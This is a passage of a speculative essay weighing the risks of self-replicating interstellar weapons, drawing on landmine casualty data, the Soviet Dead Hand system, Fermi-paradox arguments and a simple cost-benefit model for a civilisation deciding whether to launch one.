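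The sender's own extinction is worse, because no one would then have the authority to stop the weapon, and strong protection against forgery would block orders from everyone else. Potential victims might still break the cipher or capture a machine. The sender could prepare by leaving a signed stop order with a neighbour it trusted, to transmit if the sender fell silent. But the neighbour could also use the order to disarm the sender while it was still alive, and if the weapon was meant for revenge, the order would stop it just when its makers had wanted it to act.

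Descendants who reject the order may still hold valid keys, but the makers might have foreseen this and made the order impossible to cancel, because a threat is more convincing if nobody can withdraw it. Even if the keys work, it is unclear whose wishes should count. A thousand years is about 40 human generations, and the sender's settlements might disagree with one another. Later generations may also want a weapon that earlier ones gave up. In 2026, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland completed their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 agreement against antipersonnel mines, which no country had left before. All five had joined within the previous 25 years. They cited the security situation in their region, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

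### Would an expiry date help?

The makers could avoid the question of authority by ordering the machines to shut down on a fixed date. If the weapon in the example above stopped 2,000 years after launch, half of its operating life, instead of 99.9%, would come after the war, and it would never get more than 200 light years from home.

An enemy that learns a fixed shutdown date can wait for it, and the sender can keep the date secret only until someone opens a machine. If the machines shut down at random times instead, there is no date to wait for. Suppose each machine has a 50% chance of shutting down in any 500 years, whatever its age. If copying has already ended, a force of 17 million shrinks to about 4 million after 1,000 years and to about 16 after 10,000. The threat fades gradually, but a few machines stay active long after the war.

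Copying can defeat either kind of expiry. If the limit applies to a machine's age, every new machine starts at zero and the line never expires. Under the random schedule, machines that double in number more often than every 500 years outgrow the shutdowns. The sender therefore needs a fixed date that every parent passes on unchanged, and each offspring needs to know the current time. (A copy limit would not help, because it leaves the existing machines armed.)

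If the offspring sets its clock by its parent's, it copies any error in that clock. Fast flight adds another error, because at 0.99c a clock on board runs about seven times slower than one at home. A flight that lasts 2,000 years by the onboard clock therefore takes about 14,000 years at home.

Pulsars would make a better clock because they lie outside the machines. The Crab Nebula's pulsar spins about 30 times a second and slows by about 0.04% a year. A machine that knew its own position and speed could work out the date from a few such pulsars without relying on its parent. The system would still fail if a machine inherited a fault in its instructions for reading the pulsars or acting on the date.

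Amended Protocol II gives some idea of how reliable expiry has to be in practice. Its limits apply to antipersonnel mines that aircraft, artillery or missiles scatter, and to others laid outside marked and guarded areas:

| Time after laying | Most that may fail | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% | The mine destroys itself |
| 120 days | 1 in 1,000 | The mine has destroyed itself or gone dead |

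The stricter limit depends on a backup in which an essential part, such as a battery, runs down permanently. If one mine in ten survives the self-destruct mechanism, the backup has to disable 99% of the survivors. A battery works as a backup because it runs down even if the timer jams. A self-replicating machine would lose that protection because it would make fresh batteries as part of its ordinary maintenance.

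The permitted failure rate would also be far too high. If one in 1,000 stays active, a field of 10,000 mines leaves ten that can each explode once, while a force of 17 million machines leaves 17,000. If each of those machines can still build two copies per round, the force is back above its old size after seven rounds.

For other scattered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, the protocol calls for a backup that disables the mine once it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was placed. A mine cannot detect when that happens, so its designers have to guess how long the purpose will last. The sender of a self-replicating weapon would likewise have to guess how long an interstellar war would last.

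### What landmines show

Landmines provide the closest record of what happens when weapons keep working without supervision. Amended Protocol II, in force since December 1998, regulates them without banning them, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II* from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the latest annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). The total was 10% higher than in 2024 and the highest since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from MAG, a British mine-clearing charity. MAG adds that about 84% of the victims were civilians and that at least 65 states and other areas have suspected or confirmed contamination with antipersonnel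 mines. The UN human rights chief gave a lower figure of at least 58 in June, according to Euronews' *At least 58 states and territories contaminated by landmines, UN says* (2026).

Many of these casualties come from wars that are still going on. Myanmar had the most, 1,891, and both sides there are still laying mines. Syria, with 1,602, better shows what can happen after a war. Its casualties rose by more than half in the year after the Assad government fell, because people were going home. ABC News reported that Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the Monitor, called it "a post-war crisis". An interstellar peace could have the same effect if it encouraged settlers to move to stars where the machines remained.

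Clearing mines is slow but possible. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). In February 2026, Croatia's interior minister announced that the country was free of landmines, about three decades after its war ended. Lack of money is a large part of the problem. MAG says international funding increasingly goes to a handful of countries still at war, leaving much less for other heavily contaminated ones.

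A self-replicating weapon would in some ways be worse than a landmine. Mines stay where they are, and their number falls whenever one explodes or a deminer removes one. Crews clearing self-replicating machines would have to destroy them faster than they multiplied, as would anyone hunting another civilisation's probes. However, a machine with good sensors might spare some of the bystanders that a mine would kill, because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

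### A weapon meant to act for the dead

The makers of most landmines did not set out to harm anyone after the war. The Soviet Union did plan for retaliation after its leaders were dead. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was supposed to guarantee a nuclear response even if an American strike destroyed the government in Moscow. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the sequence:

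1. On warning of a possible attack, the leadership sends a preliminary command. Without it, the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. The preliminary command authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions are met.
3. The post has to confirm nuclear explosions, and establish that both the leadership and the main command post of the General Staff are gone.
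4. If the post orders a launch, special command missiles take off and transmit the order directly to the silos.

The Soviet Dead Hand system began operating in 1985 with three duty officers and used ground tremors, light and air pressure to detect an attack, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

Sources disagree about how much the officers were free to decide. *The Dead Hand* (2009) discusses interviews that raise the possibility that the system needed no human approval. RAND, an American research institute, lists a false warning of attack from Dead Hand among three possible routes to accidental nuclear war. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on in a crisis after warning the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that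 way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Podvig admits that the records are fragmentary, but documents about the decision are better evidence than interviews that only raise a possibility.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired passage in which Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, who both knew the system, said that its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was false. A self-replicating weapon could reassure its sender in the same way, making the sender less likely to strike first.

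The Soviet safeguards would be hard to reproduce across interstellar distances. Perimeter stayed inactive until leaders enabled it, and officers would then have had to decide within hours whether to launch. A command to enable a weapon 500 light years away could not reach it until 500 years after the warning. A sender that wanted revenge for a surprise attack would have to leave its weapons enabled all the time, with no officers on duty.

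Accidents that are negligible over a few decades also become likely over long periods. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If we take that, for illustration, to mean one chance in 100 million per year, a single system would have a 1% chance of an unauthorised launch in a million years. A force of 17 million machines, each built to that standard, would average one about every six years.

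### Harm that benefits nobody

A weapon that keeps killing after its makers are gone cannot protect or benefit them, so the deaths it causes are harder to justify than those in a war of self-defence.

The usual reply is that the threat of revenge may already have protected the sender by deterring an attack. A potential attacker would not have believed the threat if the revenge was sure to be called off. In 1978 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described this as a paradox of deterrence, in which it may be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. People can sometimes escape the paradox by changing their minds when the moment comes, as the officers in the Perimeter bunker could have done, but a machine with fixed orders would carry out the revenge.

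The reply is reasonable, but it should also count the people the revenge would kill. As an illustration, suppose two civilisations have 10 billion people each, and one's threat of revenge cuts the chance that the other destroys it from 20% to 5%. On average, the threat saves 1.5 billion of that civilisation's people. In the 5% of cases where the threat fails, the machines kill the attacker's 10 billion people, an average loss of 0.5 billion. The threat still saves a billion lives on average. But if the machines then went on to destroy two harmless civilisations of the same size, that gain would disappear.

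Revenge might also help someone other than the sender. Destroying an attacker could save its next victims and discourage others who see it from attacking. That argument holds only while the attacker is still dangerous. It does not justify destroying the attacker's peaceful descendants or anyone the threat never reached. It also does not apply if the sender died out from disease or another cause that was nobody's fault.

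Deterrence therefore justifies, at most, a weapon that retaliates against a proven attacker and then shuts down. A sender could build in that limit without weakening the threat much, because an attacker facing destruction has little reason to care what the weapon would do afterward.

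## Does the absence of such machines near Earth show anything?

Nobody has found a self-replicating machine in the Solar System, working or broken. The simplest explanation is that none has ever come here. According to the deadly probes hypothesis, however, astronomers have detected no other civilizations because such weapons exist and have killed all those that might have been noticed.

Brin based his case for this on the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations astronomers could detect at any one time. In effect, it multiplies the rate at which civilisations arise by how long they last. Suppose, for illustration, that one new civilisation discovers radio every century and each lasts a million years. Then 10,000 exist at once. If weapons destroy each one within a century of its first broadcast, there is only about one at a time. Life can therefore be common even if astronomers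 detect no other civilisations. *The 'Great Silence'*, the lecture summary of Brin's paper, adds that this explanation doesn't require civilisations to dislike travel.

The idea that weapons silenced other civilisations also avoids a weakness of Kowald's copying-error explanation and many others, which fail if a single civilisation behaves differently. Brin assumes that civilisations will differ unless something forces them to be alike. Weapons would make them alike by silencing them, whatever they wanted, and one release would be enough. If one new civilisation arose each century, and one in 10,000 was hostile (Brin's illustrative figure), a new hostile one would arise about every million years. Machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about that long to cross the Galaxy.

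But silence alone can't favour this hypothesis over the simplest alternative, that no other civilisation ever arose in the Galaxy, because the Galaxy would be just as quiet in either case. The hypothesis also requires the machines to work for billions of years and reach every civilisation before it spreads to other stars, since a single one that escaped could visibly settle the Galaxy.

### What Earth's survival rules out

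Earth is the only inhabited planet that anyone can examine, and nothing has destroyed it. How much its survival shows depends on what would prompt an attack. Earth's atmosphere became rich in oxygen roughly two billion years ago, according to *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998), but powerful radio transmissions began only about 90 years ago. Earth's survival is therefore stronger evidence against machines that would attack in response to oxygen than against machines that would attack in response to radio.

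Suppose a machine d light years from Earth attacks as soon as it detects its trigger. The light or radio signal takes d years to reach the machine, which then takes 10d years to reach Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. The attack therefore arrives 11d years after the signal leaves Earth.

| Trigger | Time Earth has shown it | Distance from which an attack would have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in the atmosphere | 2 billion years | about 180 million light years |
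| Strong radio signals | 90 years | about 8 light years |

The first row covers the whole Galaxy and many other galaxies. An attack from the far side of the Galaxy would take only 1.1 million years. Earth's survival is therefore evidence against any weapon that promptly attacks oxygen-rich planets, unless its makers released it very recently.

The second row covers the five stars in three systems: Alpha Centauri, Barnard's Star and Wolf 359. If one star in ten had a radio-hunting machine, there would still be a 59% chance that none of those five did. Faster machines extend the range, but only to 30 light years at half the speed of light and 45 at nearly the speed of light. If the slower machine in the second row watches its target for 50 years before setting out, its limit drops below four light years, closer than any star but the Sun.

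The deadly probes hypothesis does not need machines anywhere near that dense. If a civilisation takes 1,000 years to get from radio to starflight, a machine up to 91 light years away can reach it in time. One machine per 12,500 stars would put an average of one within that range. To leave fewer than one civilisation in 10,000 out of range, randomly scattered machines would have to be about nine times as common, or one per 1,400 stars. Ninety years of survival says almost nothing about a population that sparse. (The 1,000 years is illustrative; with 150 years, even an average of one in range would take a machine for every 40 stars or so.)

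Humanity's survival is evidence against there being a machine at every star, because one in the Solar System could have attacked decades ago. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that weapons able to destroy civilisations elsewhere would very probably have reached and destroyed humanity already, even if they copied themselves slowly. Their argument is persuasive if the machines attack life or settle every system, but much less so if they are thinly spread and wait for radio signals before attacking.

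### The missing victims

If self-replicating weapons had destroyed Earth, nobody would be here to look for them. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed to make an observation limit what the observer can see.

If a weapon destroyed, say, 99 of every 100 oxygen-rich planets before intelligent life appeared, astronomers on the hundredth would find a long, undisturbed fossil record, just as they would in a Galaxy with no weapons. If there are enough inhabited planets for some to survive either way, the astronomers can infer little from their own survival about which Galaxy they live in.

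Survival is still some evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The comparison works best if Earth was one of very few chances for observers to arise. If there were billions of firing squads, it would be no surprise that a few prisoners survived by luck.

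The selection effect is also weaker for radio, because people were already alive when the strong broadcasts began. Someone in 1936 could have predicted an attack by 2026 and been wrong. However, the radio test covers only a few stars. The oxygen test covers the Galaxy, but the selection effect weakens it most.

Failed or incomplete attacks should be easier to notice, since they leave observers behind. Brin speculated that alien settlers, fighting among themselves, caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. An asteroid aimed at a settlement would look just like a natural impact, he noted, but he put the idea near the bottom of his list of possibilities. He also noted that Earth had only simple microbes for two billion years, and that careless visitors could have changed this with their garbage. That history is some evidence against living visitors, but less so against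 sterile machines, which would leave no microbes.

The same effect weakens the assumption that life is common. In *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space* (Howell, 2014), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who studied the risk of human extinction, explains that observers must always find life on their own planet, however rare it is elsewhere. Life on Earth therefore can't show that there were many civilisations for a weapon to destroy.

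### Would the machines themselves be visible?

Hanson, an economist, objects that the weapons should have left traces. He can imagine probes that hunt other life, but he cannot imagine why they would leave the systems they visited untouched if settling them took few resources. The probes could use local material to build more machines and keep that material from competitors. Large-scale settlement should be visible, because the machines would dismantle asteroids or surround stars with solar collectors, but astronomers can explain what they see by natural processes.

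This objection is strong against machines that copy themselves without limit. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tons. If 1,000-ton machines doubled in number every century, they would use up the belt in 51 doublings, or 5,100 years. The belt is still there, so no such machines have been copying themselves here for long.

A restrained weapon would need far less material. If each 1,000-ton machine built a single replacement after a century, as in the line described earlier, the line would use about one part in 120 million of the belt's mass in two billion years. These masses and copying times are illustrative. Hanson himself accepts that small colonies would be hard to detect.

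His objection therefore allows for a weapon that stays small and hidden, but only if no machine ever lost its limit on copying itself. The untouched belt is evidence that either no such machines came here or their limits held, but it can't show which.

Hanson raised another objection in his interview with Howell. He expects that if several species released such weapons, "competing teams" of them would end up trying to smash each other. This is a reason to doubt that many such weapons share the Galaxy, but a single early weapon might destroy other species before they could build their own. Fighting also might not eliminate the machines, since large probe populations survived in Forgan's predator model.

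### Where traces could lie

If a small population did pass through, its remains might still be here. Ellery's 2025 proposals for where to look concern probes in general, but a weapon that built copies from local material would have many of the same industrial needs.

| Place | Possible trace | Why it would be hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Clays and salts left over from processing ore | Nature makes similar clays, and efficient machines would recycle the salts |
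| The Moon's surface | Factories or launchers | Small impacts would destroy and bury them |
| Lunar soil and rock | Waste from nuclear reactors | Detection needs sensitive measurements on site |
| Below the Moon's surface | Buried machines | Reaching them would require large-scale mining |
| Jupiter's atmosphere | Helium-3 missing because a ship took it for fuel | Fuel for one ship would change the amount by about one part in a trillion |

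Self-replicating machines might leave little trace on asteroids, the obvious place to start looking, because wasting material uses energy and the machines could melt down old ones for parts. Mining scars would also be hard to recognise, because many asteroids are already loose piles of rubble. Ellery gives porcelain as an exception, because machines might make it for electrical insulators and nobody could mistake it for a natural product.

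He considers the Moon a better site for factories, since its gravity makes materials easier to handle. In his scenario, thorium reactors power 1.5 million factory modules, which use two megawatts each. Thorium-232 captures a neutron and turns into uranium-233, which splits to release energy. The waste eventually includes neodymium-144 and barium-137, so unusual ratios of thorium to these two isotopes might reveal an old reactor. A natural reactor ran 1.8 billion years ago at Oklo in Gabon, and scientists discovered it in a similar way, because its ore contained too little uranium-235.

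Ellery expects power generation on this scale to leave a widespread signature, but whether it would depends on how long the factories ran. They would burn nearly 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, and the lunar crust holds about 10 trillion tonnes. A million years of operation would use one part in 2,500 of it. Ten years, enough for his 13 rounds of copying, would use at most one part in 250 million. After such a short run, a search would probably succeed only if it found the waste itself.

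Ellery also imagines that probes might bury a universal constructor on the Moon in exchange for the materials they took, where only a species with advanced mining could find it. A weapon would have no such reason to leave one, and a species that dug one up would have to work out whether it came from an explorer or an attacker.

Searches have covered only part of the Solar System. Cameras on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter have mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a metre, and an anomaly-detection program found the Apollo 15 lander in the images. Ellery concludes that such surveys rule out artefacts on the surfaces of the Earth and the Moon, but not buried ones. Searches have covered little of the rest of the Solar System in enough detail to reveal a machine ten metres across. Ellery also estimates that small impacts destroy and bury lunar equipment within 40 to 80 million years on average,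 and some materials within 300 million. The absence of artefacts on the lunar surface is therefore evidence about at most the last 7% of Earth's history.

### Slow copying under audit

Ivliev suggests why a visit might leave so little behind. He expects advanced civilisations to hand long-term strategy to AI systems that would treat uncontrolled copying as a major risk. The slow expansion he describes would therefore include local audits and limits on copying, and the probes would stay dormant for long periods and rarely transmit.

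If he is right, explorers may have visited without anyone releasing a runaway replicator. But hidden probes are only one of four explanations he considers for the lack of artefacts: no sufficiently advanced civilisation arose close enough, such civilisations expand very sparsely, their probes are too faint to detect, or they all choose not to send any. He prefers the first because it does not require many independent civilisations to behave alike.

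The same reasoning undermines his confidence in audits. Every civilisation would also have to copy its machines carefully, because one reckless or frightened civilisation could release a machine without limits. Auditing may explain why most replicators stay controlled, but not why nobody ever releases an uncontrolled one. A local audit can also fail like any other inherited safeguard, because the auditing machine copies the instructions for the audit from its parent.

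If self-replicating weapons spread quietly, our failure to see any near Earth would be especially weak evidence that there are none. A few dormant machines in the outer Solar System could have escaped every search to date. Ivliev recommends looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, and says that finding nothing even in very sensitive searches would strengthen the case that few civilisations ever reach this stage.

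### Replicators from other galaxies

Kipping extends the argument from the Galaxy to the universe in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. He models an "infection", a front that starts in one galaxy, spreads in all directions and leaves the regions it crosses unable to produce observers. Self-replicating machines are one possible cause. The share f of galaxies that a front has reached by time t is

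f(t) = 1 − exp{ −λ(t − t₀) − (4π/3) n λ u³ ∫ [ ∫ dt″/a(t″) ]³ dt′ }

Here λ is the rate at which each galaxy starts an infection, t₀ is the earliest possible starting time, n is the number of galaxies per unit volume and u is the speed of the front. The outer integral sums over all possible starting times t′ from t₀ to t. The inner integral, from t′ to t, accounts for the expansion of the universe through the scale factor a. Multiplying it by u gives the distance that a front starting at t′ has covered by time t.

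The first term in the exponent counts infections that start in the galaxy itself, and the second counts those arriving from elsewhere. Together they give the average number of infections that should have reached a galaxy by now. If that average is X, the chance that none has arrived is e⁻ˣ, so f is 1 − e⁻ˣ.

Kipping uses two starting times. The first is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows a technological species the age of the Earth to evolve. The second is more cautious and adds 2.8 billion years for the first rocky planets to form.

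| Speed of the front | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Half the universe is infected if this many galaxies have produced one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million |
| Close to c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion |

A front that moves ten times as fast needs only a thousandth as many starting points to infect the same share of the universe, because the volume it covers grows with the cube of its speed. Half of the universe is infected when X is about 0.7, and 99.9% when X is about 7, so ten times as many starting points raise the infected share from half to nearly all.

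Taken at face value, this means that replicators able to spread between galaxies and destroy life have been extraordinarily rare, if they have ever existed. But the result does not cover machines that cannot cross between galaxies. For them the second term drops out, so Earth's survival is no evidence about releases elsewhere. The model also does not fit Benford's radio-hunting bombs, because observers can evolve and look at the sky undisturbed until they start broadcasting.

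The selection effect also applies here, and Kipping shows that the conclusion depends on how one reasons about it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should think of themselves as randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. Every such observer lives in an uninfected region, whether such regions make up nearly all of the universe or a tiny part of it, so our existence tells us almost nothing about how common infections are.

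Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour possible universes with more observers. Kipping supposes that conditions that produce more civilisations also produce proportionally more infections. The number of observers then varies as X·e⁻ˣ, because increasing X produces more civilisations but leaves less room for them.

| Average infections per galaxy (X) | Share of universe infected | Observers, relative to the maximum |
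|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

On this view, the most likely universe is one in which runaway replicators, or something with the same effect, have already taken over 63% of space. Kipping adds that without such a process, the same assumption would lead us to expect a crowded sky, which astronomers do not see. He accepts that other processes could also limit the number of observers.

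This argument reverses the usual conclusion drawn from the absence of such machines, but it relies heavily on the link between civilisations and infections. If most civilisations never built replicators, or built only ones that stayed under control, a universe could have many observers and few infections. Kipping also acknowledges that philosophers have not settled how to reason about selection effects, so the absence of machines near Earth can count as evidence that nobody has released them, evidence that somebody has, or almost no evidence at all.

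## Do the risks outweigh the benefit to the sender?

The lack of such machines near Earth gives a sender little help in deciding whether to launch one, so it has to weigh the benefit against the risks directly. The simplest test ignores everyone else and asks whether the weapon makes the sender more likely to survive. It needs four numbers:

- h, the chance that a rival would destroy the sender if it never launched;
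- e, the share of that danger the weapon removes, whether by striking first, deterring attack, guarding territory or destroying other people's replicators;
- b, the chance that the weapon itself destroys the sender, through altered copies, misidentification, capture or machines that outlast their purpose;
- r, the chance that launching the weapon provokes a fatal attack.

Without the weapon, the sender survives with probability 1 − h. With it, the sender has to escape three separate dangers. If they are independent, it survives with probability (1 − h(1 − e)) × (1 − b) × (1 − r). When h, b and r are small, launching improves the sender's chances only if

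he > b + r

The weapon has to remove more danger than it adds. If h is 1% and e is 50%, then h × e is 0.5%, so b and r, which together cover everything that could go wrong, must add up to less than 0.5%, or one chance in 200.

The full formula gives these limits for other senders. All the values of h and e are illustrative.

| Sender's situation | h | e | Highest acceptable risk from launching |
|---|---|---|---|
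| No sign of any rival | 0.01% | 50% | 0.005% |
| Suspects unknown rivals | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Knows of a hostile neighbour | 30% | 50% | 18% |
| Expects to lose a war | 90% | 10% | 47% |

The sender in the last row can accept almost even odds of disaster, because it will probably die anyway. A desperate civilisation therefore has the least self-interested reason to hold back, and it would also have the least time to test its safeguards.

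The limit in the second row is easy to exceed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another civilisation notices the machines and traces them home, and a 10% chance that it then attacks and succeeds. Then r is 1%, which is twice the limit, even without counting the risk of faults in the weapon.

### Risks that outlast the threat

All these chances have to cover the same period, and a small yearly risk becomes a large one if the machines last long enough. A risk of one in a million per year adds up to 0.1% over 1,000 years and about 9.5% over 100,000, and it reaches the 0.5% allowance in about 5,000 years. To stay within the allowance for 100,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 20 million.

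If the threat from rivals is also permanent, the length of time matters much less. Suppose a rival has a one in 100,000 chance per year of destroying the sender, and the weapon halves that chance. Each year the weapon then removes five chances in a million and adds one of its own, so it lowers the sender's total risk for as long as both threats continue.

But if the rival is dangerous for only 1,000 years, the benefit stops growing at about 0.5%, while the risk from the weapon keeps growing. A government that looks only 1,000 years ahead would launch, because the benefit over that period is 0.5% and the risk is 0.1%. Over 100,000 years the risk rises to 9.5%, and nearly all of it falls on people born after the threat has gone. On these illustrative numbers, the benefit exceeds the risk only if the sender expects to end within about 5,000 years for some other reason.

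### Counting the other victims

So far the test has given no weight to anyone but the sender. Let m be the number of harmless civilisations the weapon can be expected to destroy, and w the weight the sender gives to each one's destruction, compared with its own. Launching is then worthwhile only if

he > b + r + wm

Suppose *he* is 0.5% and *b* and *r* total 0.1%, so the sender is 0.4% better off by the selfish test. The table shows how little weight is needed to cancel that gain. The last column assumes every civilisation has 10 billion people.

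| Harmless civilisations destroyed, on average | Launching is worthwhile only if w is below | The sender must value 10 billion strangers less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 25 | 400 million of its own people |
| 1 | 1 in 250 | 40 million |
| 10 | 1 in 2,500 | 4 million |
| 99 | about 1 in 25,000 | 400,000 |

The last row uses the earlier example, in which a 99% accurate test wrongly marks 99 of 10,000 civilisations for destruction. The row above it could describe a much safer weapon, with a one in 1,000 chance of escaping control and destroying all 10,000. Even then, the benefit would outweigh the risk only for a sender who cared very little about strangers.

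A defender of the weapon could reply that it also saves other civilisations by destroying those that would have attacked them. In the same example, the machines destroy 99 hostile civilisations along with the 99 harmless ones. If each hostile civilisation would otherwise have destroyed two others, launching saves 198 civilisations and destroys 198. If each would have destroyed more than two, launching saves more civilisations than it destroys.

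This is the best moral argument for launching, but it depends on how common hostile civilisations are, which the sender would not know before launch. If only one in 1,000 is hostile, the same test destroys about 10 hostile civilisations and 100 harmless ones. The launch would then save more civilisations than it destroys only if each hostile one would otherwise have killed more than 11 others.

### Safer ways to get the same protection

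The test also makes the weapon look better than it should by comparing it only with doing nothing. A sender worried about rivals could instead stay silent, watch for them, defend its own planets or build weapons that do not copy themselves.

Staying silent lowers the chance that a rival finds the sender. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a civilisation like ours from 200 parsecs (about 650 light years) away. Planetary radar might be detectable from thousands of light years away. A rival with similar telescopes could find us from the same distances, and about 4.6 million stars lie within 650 light years. A silent sender gives up radio and radar but adds almost nothing to b or r. However, it cannot call back signals it has already sent, and silence does not protect it against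 machines that visit every star.

Watching for rivals lets the sender delay an irreversible decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hostile rival exists and a 20% chance that such a rival would destroy the sender, giving the 1% used above. Suppose also that if the rival exists, telescopes have an 80% chance of revealing it in time. A sender that launches only on such evidence gives up a fifth of the benefit, or 0.1 percentage points. But it has only a 4% chance of launching, so it runs the weapon's risks one twenty-fifth as often. On these illustrative figures, waiting is better unless b and r together are below about 0.1%. Corbet adds that civilisations might detect each other's stray radio signals before any of them builds self-replicating probes. A sender that detected its rival this way would also know where to aim an ordinary missile.

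The makers of defences kept at home can inspect them and correct mistakes within hours. How well these defences work depends mainly on warning time. If sensors one light year out detect a missile moving at a tenth of the speed of light, their signal reaches home nine years before the missile does. If the missile moves at 99% of the speed of light, the signal arrives less than four days before it. Home defences would therefore be much more useful against slow attackers than fast ones. Each settlement at another star would also need its own defences.

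Weapons that do not replicate can still go wrong, but their number can only fall. If each weapon makes an unauthorised attack once every 100 million years on average, as in the earlier illustration, a force of 50 missiles would make one about every two million years, while 17 million self-replicating machines would make one about every six years.

A sender can also combine these measures. Suppose, for illustration, that silence, home defences and a small missile force each remove 30% of the remaining danger. Together they cut h from 1% to 0.34%. A self-replicating weapon that halved the rest would remove only 0.17 percentage points, so its limit for b and r would fall from 0.5% to 0.17%. These measures are weakest against another civilisation's replicators, which can outgrow any fixed force.

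### Would prudent civilisations refuse to build them?

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that any civilisation able to build self-replicating probes would be wise enough not to. They were replying to Tipler's claim that no other intelligent species exists. As Wiley describes their argument, an altered probe might destroy its makers' home world, or escape its limits and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into copies of itself. Prudent civilisations would foresee this and ban the technology, so the Galaxy could be full of such civilisations and still contain no probes.

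Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler did. Their argument is therefore most convincing for machines with no effective limit on their numbers. Sagan and Newman were also discussing explorers, and a civilisation that accepted their argument would have even more reason to ban weapons, which can attack without being altered first.

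Wiley replies that if we cannot imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans suffering such a failure as they explored the Galaxy, we should not expect it of intelligent probes either. He distinguishes three ways runaway machines might arise: malice, a reckless release of crude machines, and the failure of a highly intelligent probe sent by a benevolent civilisation. He sets malice aside because neither side in the debate had it in mind. His comparison with humans is much less reassuring about weapons, since intelligent people have often attacked the wrong target, changed sides or turned on their own governments.

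Wiley's estimate of how many probes should have reached the Solar System also implies that nearly all civilisations would have to observe the ban. He multiplies the number of societies that have ever arisen (counting settlements at other stars separately) by the share that send probes, the number of missions each sends and the share of the Galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest values are 100,000 societies, with a tenth of them sending one mission each and each mission reaching 1% of the Galaxy. These values give 100 probes in the Solar System. For the number to fall below one, at least 99.9% of societies would have to send none. With his highest values, no more than one society in 100 billion could send any.

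A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that governments built nuclear weapons even though those are suicidal too. This is good evidence that knowing about a danger does not stop people from building a weapon, but weaker evidence that it would not stop them from releasing one. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because a finished warhead can sit in a silo while its owners reconsider. A sender could also build a self-replicating weapon and keep it at home, but would have to give up that control to use it.

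Ellery doubts that a ban on self-replicating machines is realistic. In his 2022 article on limiting their numbers, he argues that their economic value makes people unlikely to give them up, so engineers should concentrate on controlling how they spread. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, he calls the machines an inevitable economic development because exponential growth makes almost any project cheap to start.

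This is a strong argument against a ban on all self-replicating machines, but most of the value he has in mind comes from factories on the Moon and from exploration. A civilisation could keep both and ban only the weapon. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because the same factory could build peaceful machines or weapons. Peaceful use would also give more people the skills and equipment to build a weapon.

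### When another encounter is no longer worth the risk

Corbet suggests why civilisations might stop before filling the Galaxy even if they never agreed on a ban. He supposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, with technology somewhat, but not vastly, more advanced than ours. Explorers would learn a great deal from the first few they met and much less from the hundredth, but the fear that probes might go "berserk" would remain. The ratio of benefit to risk would therefore fall with each encounter and with time, until boredom and fear outweighed curiosity.

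As an illustration, Corbet puts that point at 100 encounters. If 100,000 civilisations are spread evenly through the Galaxy and the probes advance at a thousandth of the speed of light, they reach the hundredth civilisation after about 1.85 million years, some 1,800 light years from their launch point. With 10,000 civilisations, they reach it after 5.7 million years, at a distance of nearly 6,000 light years.

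The machines would not stop just because their makers lost interest. While the news travelled home and an order to stop travelled back, the front would advance less than four light years at Corbet's slow pace, but about 400 light years at a tenth of the speed of light.

Corbet's argument is about explorers, which give their sender knowledge, whereas a weapon gives its sender protection. The ratio of benefit to risk could still fall with distance if far-off rivals are less dangerous than near ones. Suppose that the danger from a rival falls with the square of its distance and that every machine adds the same risk. The number of stars at a given distance rises with the square of that distance, so the total danger removed grows in proportion to the radius the machines cover. The number of machines, and the risk from them, grows with the cube of that radius.

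| Radius in light years | Machines, one per star | Danger removed | Danger added | Net change in the sender's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17,000 | 0.10% | 0.02% | +0.08% |
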